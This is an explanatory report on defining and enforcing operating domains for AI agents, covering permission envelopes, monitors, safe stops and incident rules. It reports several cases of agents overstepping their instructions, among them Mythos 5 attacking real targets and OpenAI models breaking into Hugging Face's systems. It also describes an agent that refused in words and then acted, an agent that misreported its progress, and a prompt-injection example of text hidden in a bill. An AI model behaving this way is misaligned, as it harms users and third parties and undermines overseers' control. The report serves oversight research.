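| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The field of use, with 17 examples such as law, finance and health | Human health |
| Users and agents | The people who use the system, build it, supply its data or check its output | End user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm arises, such as the data, model or interface | Training data |
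| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, age or disability | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, money or computing power | Data |

The categories are columns in a table of hazards. An assessor works through their combinations, asks what could go wrong in each, scores each hazard and looks for ways to reduce it. This helps find hazards, since a developer who has to fill in the column on protected characteristics is more likely to notice a gap in the training data.

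But the table doesn't enforce a limit, so completing that row wouldn't stop the classifier from giving a result for a skin tone its developers had never tested. Most of the categories describe who could get hurt and how, while a car's domain describes conditions the car can be inside or outside. To turn the row into a limit, the developer would have to state a range of skin tones and add software that checked the skin tone in each photograph and rejected those outside the range. The eye-screening software IDx-DR does something similar when it gives no result for poor-quality images.

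### Small domains with their own guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) focus more on enforcement in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that engineers can't understand a learned system well enough to trust it alone, and should add a simpler, conventionally built guard that steps in when the AI is about to do something dangerous. A single guard for all conditions tends to step in too often or too crudely, for example by braking hard.

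They therefore suggested several guards, each for a small set of conditions called a "micro-ODD", a term from earlier work. In traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar connected to the emergency brake. On a highway, it might be longer-range cameras and a control that reduces speed. A separate detector would recognise the current conditions and select the matching guard. The detector would have to be very reliable, but its task may be simple enough to do without AI.

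An AI agent could have similar guards for different kinds of action. One could check that each file the agent opens belongs to the current project, and another could check the payee and amount of each payment against an approved invoice. Choosing the right guard would often be easier than on the road, because the agent has to call a tool to act, and ordinary software can detect which tool it called. But the payment guard couldn't determine whether the invoice was for something the company needed.

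### Limits on autonomy, tools and permissions

Other researchers start with how independently the agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user is an operator who directs all the work at level 1, a collaborator who shares the work at level 2, a consultant who gives advice at level 3, an approver who signs off certain actions at level 4, and an observer who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch at level 5. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels and cites SAE's driving levels as a scale that regulation and industry practice can be based on.

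Like SAE's levels, these are a poor guide to risk unless a domain is also specified. Feng and colleagues describe a single agent working at all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. An agent that manages a calendar and one that runs a payroll could both be at level 4. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent can do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a second scale for agency in regulated settings.

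Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed an "autonomy certificate" that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work with a given model, set of tools and environment. An outside body would test the agent and issue the certificate. The developer would have to renew it if the model, tools or environment changed, although minor changes could get a faster review. California does not require companies to renew their autonomous driving permits when the software changes.

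*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row. Its main concern is catastrophic risk from agents that plan far ahead. In an open-ended environment, regulators can't define or observe every dangerous state, but the developer knows the possible actions and the agent can count the ones it takes. In the simplest version, if experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, the regulator allows sequences of T.

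The effect of a limit on the number of actions depends on what counts as one action. A single command can start a program that makes thousands of changes, so a limit of 50 actions might restrict one agent tightly and another hardly at all. Osogami also assumes that each action is harmless by itself, because developers can remove the harmful ones. Removing them works for some tools, but a company may have good reasons to let an agent delete database records.

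Several proposals from 2026 combine these limits. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope" with five parts: permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules that must always hold, regulations, and a level of autonomy. In its example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag suspicious transactions, file reports with the authorities and pass cases to a person, but it may not approve loans or make trades. It must never tell a customer that it has reported them. A run complies only if every step satisfies the whole envelope.

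They also tested a way to generate test cases from a structured description of an industry's rules. These cases covered 48% of the regulatory requirements they had collected, compared with 33% for a common method that invents typical customers.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term operational design domain. Its version covers physical surroundings, sensor conditions and context such as time of day, and adds governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social context, such as privacy. In the paper's example, a care-home robot told to visit three rooms skips one because a clinical procedure is under way there. Within the domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets the robot's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and how far it may go before a checkpoint. If conditions get worse, the robot loses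 some of this freedom or moves to a minimal risk condition.

The domain of a purely digital agent can also shrink. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owner has tested under certain market assumptions. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the control software can lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Similarly, Waymo tightens its cars' operating limits before a storm.

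Shajari also deals with orders already queued when the limits drop. The software gives each set of limits a version number and rejects any order approved under an earlier version. So far Shajari has tested the system only with a simulated broker.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) comes closest to a full list of what to specify. Its "Agent Operating Envelope" covers permitted and prohibited actions, accounts, data, tools, counterparties (the people and organisations the agent deals with), operating limits, duration, and the conditions for escalating a case or revoking permission. The paper illustrates the envelope with a fictional bank assistant, but its effect on the quality of decisions has not yet been tested.

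### A worked domain for an airline agent

The table below applies a similar list to an imaginary agent that handles an airline's customer chats. The numbers are invented, but the rules on flown flights and compensation come from τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents.

| What to specify | Software can enforce | A matter of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | The agent can only search, book, change, cancel and refund | Whether a request is really about the customer's travel |
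| Tools | Five booking functions, with no web browser, email or code | Nothing |
| Data | Only the records of the customer who has logged in | Which details are relevant to the request |
| Accounts | The agent's own login, which works only in the booking system | Nothing |
| Counterparties | Refunds go only to the card that paid | Whether the person typing is the account holder |
| Spending | Up to $300 per refund and $20,000 a day across all chats | Whether a customer has asked for compensation, without which the agent may not offer any |
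| Duration | 30 minutes or 40 tool calls per chat | Whether a long chat is still making progress |
| Reversibility | The agent can't cancel a flown flight, and the customer confirms other cancellations on a fixed screen | Whether the customer understands what they will lose |
| Hand-over | Refunds over the limit and three failed tool calls in a row | Whether a customer is distressed or a case is unusual |

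Software can enforce a rule if ordinary code can check both the condition and the action. For example, a booking system can compare the customer's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it, and the agent can't bypass the check. If a rule requires judgement, an employee or a second AI model can check it, but the model will sometimes be wrong.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the written rules for three test agents (customer service, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant) and judged that code could enforce 93 of 126, or 74%. For τ²-Bench the figure was 42 of 51. Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as comparing two fields before a tool runs. The medical rules are weaker evidence because the researchers had AI models write them and asked for verifiable ones.

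Most of the other rules governed tone, prohibited making things up, set the order of a conversation, or required common sense. The compensation rule requires common sense because customers ask for compensation in many ways. The airline could make it enforceable by blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", as Hong and colleagues suggest, but a customer who wrote "you should pay for my hotel" would then get no compensation. California's mileage rules for test cars make a similar trade, replacing a question about safety with a number that officials can check.

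Some limits have to apply to all the chats together. If 1,000 customers found a phrase that always produced a $300 refund, the airline could lose $300,000 in a day without exceeding the limit on any single refund. The daily limit would stop the loss at $20,000. Cuneo and colleagues likewise ask organisations to approve the whole envelope, including sequences of actions and total exposure.

Handing over also needs planning, because the agent may be halfway through a job. If it cancels a customer's flight and reaches its time limit before booking the replacement, the customer has no flight. The airline could avoid this by making the exchange a single operation that either goes through or changes nothing. For the fictional bank, Cuneo and colleagues have the payment system respond to a time-out by checking whether the payment went through, instead of paying again. They also tie the client's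 approval to the exact payee, amount and date, so changing any of these requires a new approval.

The imaginary Detroit taxi service's table describes the world around the car, such as streets, weather and light. It doesn't need to list what the car may do, because a car can only steer, change speed and signal. The airline table, by contrast, consists mostly of things the agent may do. An agent's abilities depend on the tools connected to it, so the domain has to list those tools.

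### Why this is harder than for a car

A robotaxi passenger chooses a destination, and the software can look it up and refuse the trip before the car moves. An agent's user might write "sort out my trip". The agent has to interpret that request before anything can check it against the list of tasks, and people don't always agree on the interpretation. In one test for sales agents, Hong and colleagues found two almost identical questions about whether a lead (a possible customer) was qualified. No single rule could produce both expected answers, since one was a refusal on privacy grounds and the other was a normal reply.

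Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions into checkable rules as an open problem. They check a plan against the user's intent and the rules, then check the state of the world, and then monitor the actions. If these three checks hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, they all hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. If each probability is 99%, the guarantee is 97%. The translation matters because if the check on intent holds only 80% of the time, the guarantee can't exceed 80%, however good the other two checks are.

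Instructions can also come from someone other than the user. The bank assistant reads bills, and a criminal could hide text in a bill telling it to pay someone else. This differs from driving, where a false road sign can confuse a car but can't give it a new destination.

Most of an agent's surroundings have not been mapped in advance. Waymo surveys streets before its cars drive on them, while an agent on the web may open a page that changed that morning. Bloomfield and Rushby add that sensors detect only the physical world, whereas most human dealings also involve people's thoughts and conventions. An agent editing a shared document may need to know who wrote it, who relies on it and whether the team has agreed to stop changing it. Driving also depends on conventions, but a highway code records many of them.

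Nobody can list every driving situation, as Wiesbrock points out, but engineers know that rain, light and lane width matter. It is much harder to know which attributes matter for office work. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It missed two matches because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Few people writing a domain for that agent would have thought to include accents as a condition.

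Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the context. The same command can delete a folder of temporary files or the only copy of a client's records. Drivers face this problem less often, because running a red light, for example, is nearly always wrong. Hong and colleagues found that even the tests for agents conflict. One requires an agent always to ask the user before sharing private information, while another requires it to judge whether sharing is appropriate in the setting. At level 4 on the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the agent asks for approval before consequential actions, but they acknowledge that it may be hard to tell which actions are consequential.

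Often the people who know the context haven't written it down. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit rules, such as a marking guide, from implicit ones, such as a teacher's sense of what shows that a pupil has understood. Someone has to draw out the implicit rules before a system can use them. Explicit rules may need correcting too. Staff at an audit office found inconsistencies in their own criteria only after working with an AI model.

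Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, although an employer might approve either tool alone. With ten tools there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls and 10²⁰ sequences of twenty, so nobody can review them individually. One remedy is information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and blocks it from leaving by an unauthorised route. In the three sets of rules that Hong and colleagues studied, only five of the 93 enforceable rules needed information-flow control or a rule about the order of steps. The agents in that study had a few specialised tools, so the share would probably be higher for an agent with a browser, a mailbox and a command line.

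Finally, users can change what a general-purpose agent is for. A passenger can't give a robotaxi a new kind of task, but an agent's user can connect a bank account one day and ask for medical advice the next. Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use, so the agent would need two new assessments in two days. An autonomy certificate would need renewal whenever the user connected a new kind of tool.

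### Can companies just confine agents to narrow jobs?

One reply is that companies don't have to write a domain for everything a model can do, because they already give agents specific jobs. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) describes turning a general-purpose model into a specialised "Job Performer" by surrounding it with a defined body of knowledge, a set of tools and an approval step. Bloomfield and Rushby think developers can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function, such as an agent that makes travel arrangements. A narrow product can even remove hazards that the underlying model has. For example, a medical-advice service doesn't need to be able to ask its model about chemical weapons. Utah's prescription services take the same approach, with a fixed list of drugs.

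The evidence supports this reply when the company puts the limits in software. Many companies may instead write them in the prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts. When Hong and colleagues gave agents the rules only in the prompt, the agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. On τ²-Bench, changing the model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Both models are old as of December 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a lower average violation rate can't assure a company that an agent will never take a prohibited action.

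Enforcing the same rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The researchers suggest that a blocked action gives the agent a clear error message, so it tries something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. At least for narrow agents, then, a hard limit doesn't have to make the product less useful.

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent safety and security. Only five of the 25 tests for agents with a specific job stated verifiable rules for the agent, and none of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents did. This difference fits the view that rules are easier to write when the tasks and tools are limited, but a narrow job doesn't guarantee that anyone has written them down. Researchers wrote these tests, so companies may be more careful about their own products.

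The reply fails for general-purpose agents. Hong and colleagues put ChatGPT's agent mode and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this group because they handle a wide range of tasks with broad tools. A company can tightly confine some coding work by giving the agent a copy of one project, a login that can only propose changes, a spending cap and no internet connection. Version control, which keeps every earlier state of the files, makes most edits easy to undo.

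Other entries in the table are much harder to fill in for a coding agent. Its main tool is often a command line, which can run almost any program, so permission to use it does little to narrow down what the agent will do. Removing the internet connection removes many dangers but also stops the agent from downloading software libraries it may need. The list of tasks is the hardest entry, because a request to write a program that copies files to another computer could be for a backup or for theft.

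The agent's output also leaves the domain, whereas a robotaxi leaves nothing comparable behind after a trip. Code that the company accepts may run on customers' computers, with access to data the agent never had. The limits on the agent don't apply there, so the company has to rely on reviewing and testing the code.

A general-purpose agent could instead work as a collection of narrow ones, much like the guards for micro-ODDs. The user would choose "travel" or "expenses", so a model wouldn't have to infer the task from a sentence, and the software would load the matching tools, limits and hand-over rules. The developer would still have to check the collection as a whole, since an agent that invests a client's savings mustn't spend money set aside for a bill. The agent could also do only the jobs already specified, which would remove much of the reason for using a general-purpose agent.

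## Can anyone tell when an AI agent has left its domain?

Software can immediately catch an agent that contacts a forbidden address or exceeds its budget, but it is much harder to tell whether an agent is still doing what its user wanted. In one large test in 2026, agents went beyond their instructions in about a fifth of runs.

### What a monitor can observe

A car's limits are mostly physical, so engineers can usually measure them. If a car fails to notice deep water, a gauge in the road could still measure the depth. An AI agent's limits can depend on whether its user consented, which no instrument can measure.

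| How to check | Conditions | Example | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforce the limit from outside | Network addresses, credentials, spending, time | A firewall blocks every site that isn't on a list | Harmful use of a permitted site |
| Read the logs afterwards | Files opened, messages sent, records changed, order of steps | An auditor finds that the agent wrote to a customer before a manager approved the text | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
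| Make a judgement | Purpose, consent, who is affected | A manager decides whether "tidy up the client list" included deleting former clients | Cases that nobody refers to the manager |

A firewall doesn't need to understand the agent, so it works even if the model is confused or someone has tricked it, but it has to be set up correctly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents in cybersecurity tests where the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it was connected to the real internet, so the written domain Claude had been given didn't match the enforced one.

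Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It could work on that scale because contact with the internet leaves recognisable traces, whereas an agent that misunderstands what its user wanted may leave a log that looks normal.

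*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals require 11 of them, and the other seven overreach. Software can recognise four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data. Spending, sending and deleting each include both required actions and overreach, so a rule that catches every purchase can't separate the purchases the user wanted from the others. Five of the actions fit none of the four categories, so they run without any check.

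*Beyond OAuth* (2026) tries to turn the user's purpose into something software can enforce. Its system, PAuth, allows the operations that a request implies and shows the user a permission dialog for anything else. Its test set contains 100 ordinary tasks and 634 calls that deviate from them. PAuth suits a request to pay a particular bill, but it is harder to apply to an instruction to read a file and do what it says, because the necessary operations are unknown until the agent opens the file. The paper suggests that the agent resolve such references before it submits the task.

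### How often agents overstep

Early tests measured whether models could apply written rules to a question. *GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,272 such problems, such as deciding under a shop's rules whether two products were identical. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 87% right. GPT-4o scored 86% with the rules and 81% without them, so common sense accounted for most of its score. The models only answered questions, so the test couldn't show what they would do with access to someone's mailbox.

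In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. For each task, the researchers defined what counted as finishing it and which actions were out of bounds. They tested four models from 2026 in three kinds of agent software, at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs.

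Agents took a listed out-of-bounds action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setup of Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed in bounds, since 19.1% of completed runs also included an out-of-bounds action.

| What differed | One version | The other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
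| Source of pressure to overstep | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% | Malicious text: 17.6% |
| Effect of the out-of-bounds action | Direct harm: 17.9% | No direct harm: 20.8% |
| Contact with the user before finishing | Asked: 14.0% | Didn't ask: 21.6% |

The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance. Agents that asked first overstepped less often, even after the researchers controlled for model, software, reasoning effort and subject area. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the boundary is easier to see.

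The test left the out-of-bounds actions technically possible, so it measured whether the agents would avoid them on their own. A product that blocked those actions in code would do better. But the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance, and the agents may have overstepped in other ways. An AI judge scored the runs, and in 97 of 100 it agreed with a human about whether the agent had overstepped. That is encouraging for automated monitoring, but the judge had a list of forbidden actions for each task, which a company's monitor usually won't have.

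These tasks had a five-minute limit. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after a long conversation. In their example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. After a long, harmless conversation about other things, the user asks the agent to continue with the inbox, either repeating the rule or leaving the agent to remember it.

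Across 103 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule 12.4% of the time when it had to remember the rule after a long conversation, and 1.0% of the time when the user repeated it. After a short conversation, the rate was 1.0% whether or not the user repeated the rule. Four other large models broke the rule 8.9% to 9.7% of the time after a long conversation, and 0.2% to 2.9% of the time when the user repeated it. None of these cases involved an attacker.

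Shen and colleagues also calculate how such a risk accumulates. If an agent has a probability of at least ε of breaking a rule at each opportunity, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% risk each time, that is 63% after 100 opportunities. The total risk doesn't have to approach certainty if the risk at each opportunity falls quickly enough.

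One way to keep an agent from forgetting its rules is to store them outside the conversation. The researchers built a system that stores each rule separately, shows the agent the relevant ones again when a task resumes, and checks each proposed action before it takes effect. In their tests, GPT-5.5 no longer broke forgotten rules when it used this system. A language model still decides which old rules apply to the new task, so the check can miss a rule the model fails to retrieve.

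*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found across more than 3,100 runs that the mix of failures by AI agents changes as tasks get longer. Early planning mistakes carry forward, and agents lose track of constraints. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, one cause is software that shortens an agent's history to save space. The software keeps what seems useful for the task and may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up yet.

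A monitor can't rely on what the agent says, either. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes agents that refused in words to delete a patient's record, then read the database and tried to delete the record anyway. The study covered only four tasks and used models that are now old, so it shows that this can happen but not how often current agents do it.

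The record of an agent's run often contains evidence that something is wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. These were mostly failures to answer a question correctly rather than breaches of permission, but they still show that an alert doesn't help much unless it leads to a fix.

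Developers have begun to treat scope as a condition for release. In autumn 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model pushed ahead without asking users for permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### What is a safe stop for an agent?

The nearest equivalent of a car's minimal risk condition for an agent is a state in which it has stopped acting, left nothing dangerously half done, and told someone who can deal with the rest. Switching the agent off may not achieve this. An agent switched off after moving 300 of 500 supplier records to a new database leaves both databases incomplete, and the staff may not know which one to trust.

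The agent also has to stop when it reaches a limit. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but one trained for long tasks often kept trying. OpenAI paused internal use of that model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's tests before deployment had missed these kinds of failure. It is therefore more dependable to have other software stop the agent by withdrawing its access.

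**Roll-back** returns the work to an earlier saved state. It suits documents and code with a version history, but it can't unsend an email. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

In the main example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague for a file location. It renamed its own chat account after the colleague, sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account with the wrong name, so someone would have had to rename it separately, which engineers call compensation.

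Roll-back can also cause an agent to repeat an action. If an agent pays a bill and the software then restores the agent to a point before the payment, it may pay again. Ordinary payment systems prevent this by giving each request a unique key and rejecting duplicates. But an agent writes a new request each time, so the wording or content may differ and the key may not match.

Read-only mode lets the agent look things up and explain what it has done, but not change anything, so it can still help whoever investigates. It doesn't finish moving the records or put back the 300 already moved, and it is the wrong response if the agent's mistake was reading private files.

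**Hand-over to a person** works if enough people are available and they get a clear account of what the agent has done, what is still pending and what can't be undone. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents asked the user something before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and a simulated user was always there to answer. At that rate, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would receive at least 3,180 questions a day. Answering them at two minutes each would take at least 106 hours of staff time. Staff who approve hundreds of requests may also stop reading them carefully. Waymo's remote assistants faced a similar backlog during the San Francisco power cut.

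The best way to stop therefore depends on what the agent was doing:

| When the agent stops | A reasonable response | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It was editing files with a version history | Roll back | Copies that someone has already used |
| It sent a payment but got no confirmation | Switch to read-only, check whether the payment went through, then hand over | A late or duplicate payment |
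| It sent a message to the wrong person | Hand over, so that a person can send a correction | The recipient has read it |
| It was halfway through moving records | Finish or undo the move, then stop | A few seconds of further activity |

The last row means that an agent sometimes has to keep acting briefly after it leaves its domain, as a car does when it pulls over. Designers can reduce this need with all-or-nothing operations like the airline agent's flight exchange.

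### A test with an open connection

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice then, and had the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it acted against a real software project. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

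The testers meant the domain to be the simulated network, but the one they enforced included the whole internet. The model therefore had to judge which targets were part of the exercise, and it judged badly. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models.

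According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made it look justified. But Anthropic said that its internal systems as a whole would have flagged it immediately.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. This signal was like a physical measurement, because network traffic can be measured without relying on the agent's account of itself. AISI has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Because these were hacking tests with safeguards off, the nine runs out of 43 don't indicate how often an ordinary product would do this.

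### A training run that took hours to stop

In September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access. The company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

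OpenAI already had a procedure for this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in August, after OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, it told staff to pause a run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. So in September OpenAI detected the departure quickly but handled the exit badly, much as Waymo's cars detected the dark traffic lights and then blocked the junctions. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with no live internet access.

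In November it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job has an ID, and the computers that run the model check with Control Room that the job may continue before they produce more output. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The delay exists because the computers store permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. If Control Room fails, the computers refuse all requests.

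This makes the stop independent of the code that individual researchers write, but it covers only part of a safe stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running without the model, so a program the agent had already started could continue. The 35 seconds also begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job, and that decision took most of the time in September. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

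Monitoring this closely adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company considers this worthwhile because the Hugging Face incident showed that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone.

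Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the 2026 incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". The September event is an exception because the monitor worked but the response failed.

### Crash reports and agent incidents

Robotaxi companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, but most of what the public knows about AI agent incidents comes from voluntary disclosures, in which each organisation decides what to count and how much detail to give. AISI published its own incident report, OpenAI runs a series of reports on misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic described the four cases it found in its records.

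The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and California requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. Both laws mainly cover severe harm, such as deaths, so an agent that deletes the wrong emails would rarely trigger a report.

A reporting rule based on harm would miss a lot of overstepping. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 36.6% of it happened in tasks where the out-of-bounds action caused no direct safety or privacy harm. Crash statistics likewise miss violations that don't cause a crash, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed. But a school bus has a camera, and another driver or a police officer usually notices a crash. If an agent reads a file it shouldn't have, the only record may be in the company's log.

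A useful rate would also need a measure of how much the agents had been used. AISI published both numbers for its tests, which show that Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs. For agents on sale, usage could be counted in tasks, hours or tool calls, and each would give a different rate. An agent that answers a thousand simple questions has far fewer chances to overstep than one that spends a day managing a company's accounts.

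## Is it enough to limit deployment and leave training alone?

For narrow products it often is, but for the most capable general-purpose models it probably isn't. Regulators can leave the training of self-driving software largely alone because five things are roughly true of cars:

- Driving software can't hurt anyone while engineers are still training it, because it isn't yet controlling a car on the road.
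- A company needs a permit to test on public roads.
- Each car can harm only what is near it.
- The operator can recall the whole fleet or change its software.
- The software has no aims that conflict with its limits.

Even cars don't fit this list perfectly, since one problem stranded much of a fleet during the San Francisco power cut. General AI systems fit it much less well.

### Danger before release

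If Waymo trains an unsafe driving model, testers have a good chance of catching the problem in simulation, and a thief who copied the software would still need cars and sensors to use it. A general-purpose AI model can do useful work, and therefore harm, as soon as it runs on a computer with access to anything important.

Companies also use their models in-house long before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), an analysis for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Staff can use such models for anything from office work to designing the next model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the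 broadest confirmed role.

Training can be risky too. To train an agent, a company may let the model use real software tools and reward successful attempts, so the model is operating computers before it is deployed. The OpenAI model that gained internet access in September was still in training at the time.

People who want to regulate only deployment can reply that in-house use and training runs should count as deployment. A company could define a domain for each, covering which staff may use the model, which machines it may reach and when it must stop. An authority could check the containment without judging the training data or the algorithm. But this wouldn't limit how capable the model becomes inside its domain, and a more capable model is harder to contain.

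### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The Hugging Face attack didn't fit neatly into either category, because OpenAI meant to run a contained test but the models ended up on real servers.

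By early September 2026, the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the AI Act, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the information requests.

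Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to models that are still in testing. A Commission official partly disagreed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official told reporters that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission also told MLex that in-house use, including this kind of testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that was not enough for legal certainty.

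If the Act applies only after a model escapes, as the official reads it, the duty to assess the risk of an escape starts too late to prevent one. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would avoid this problem. That fits the Commission's view, reported in Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, but it is less clear how it fits an exemption for everything before release.

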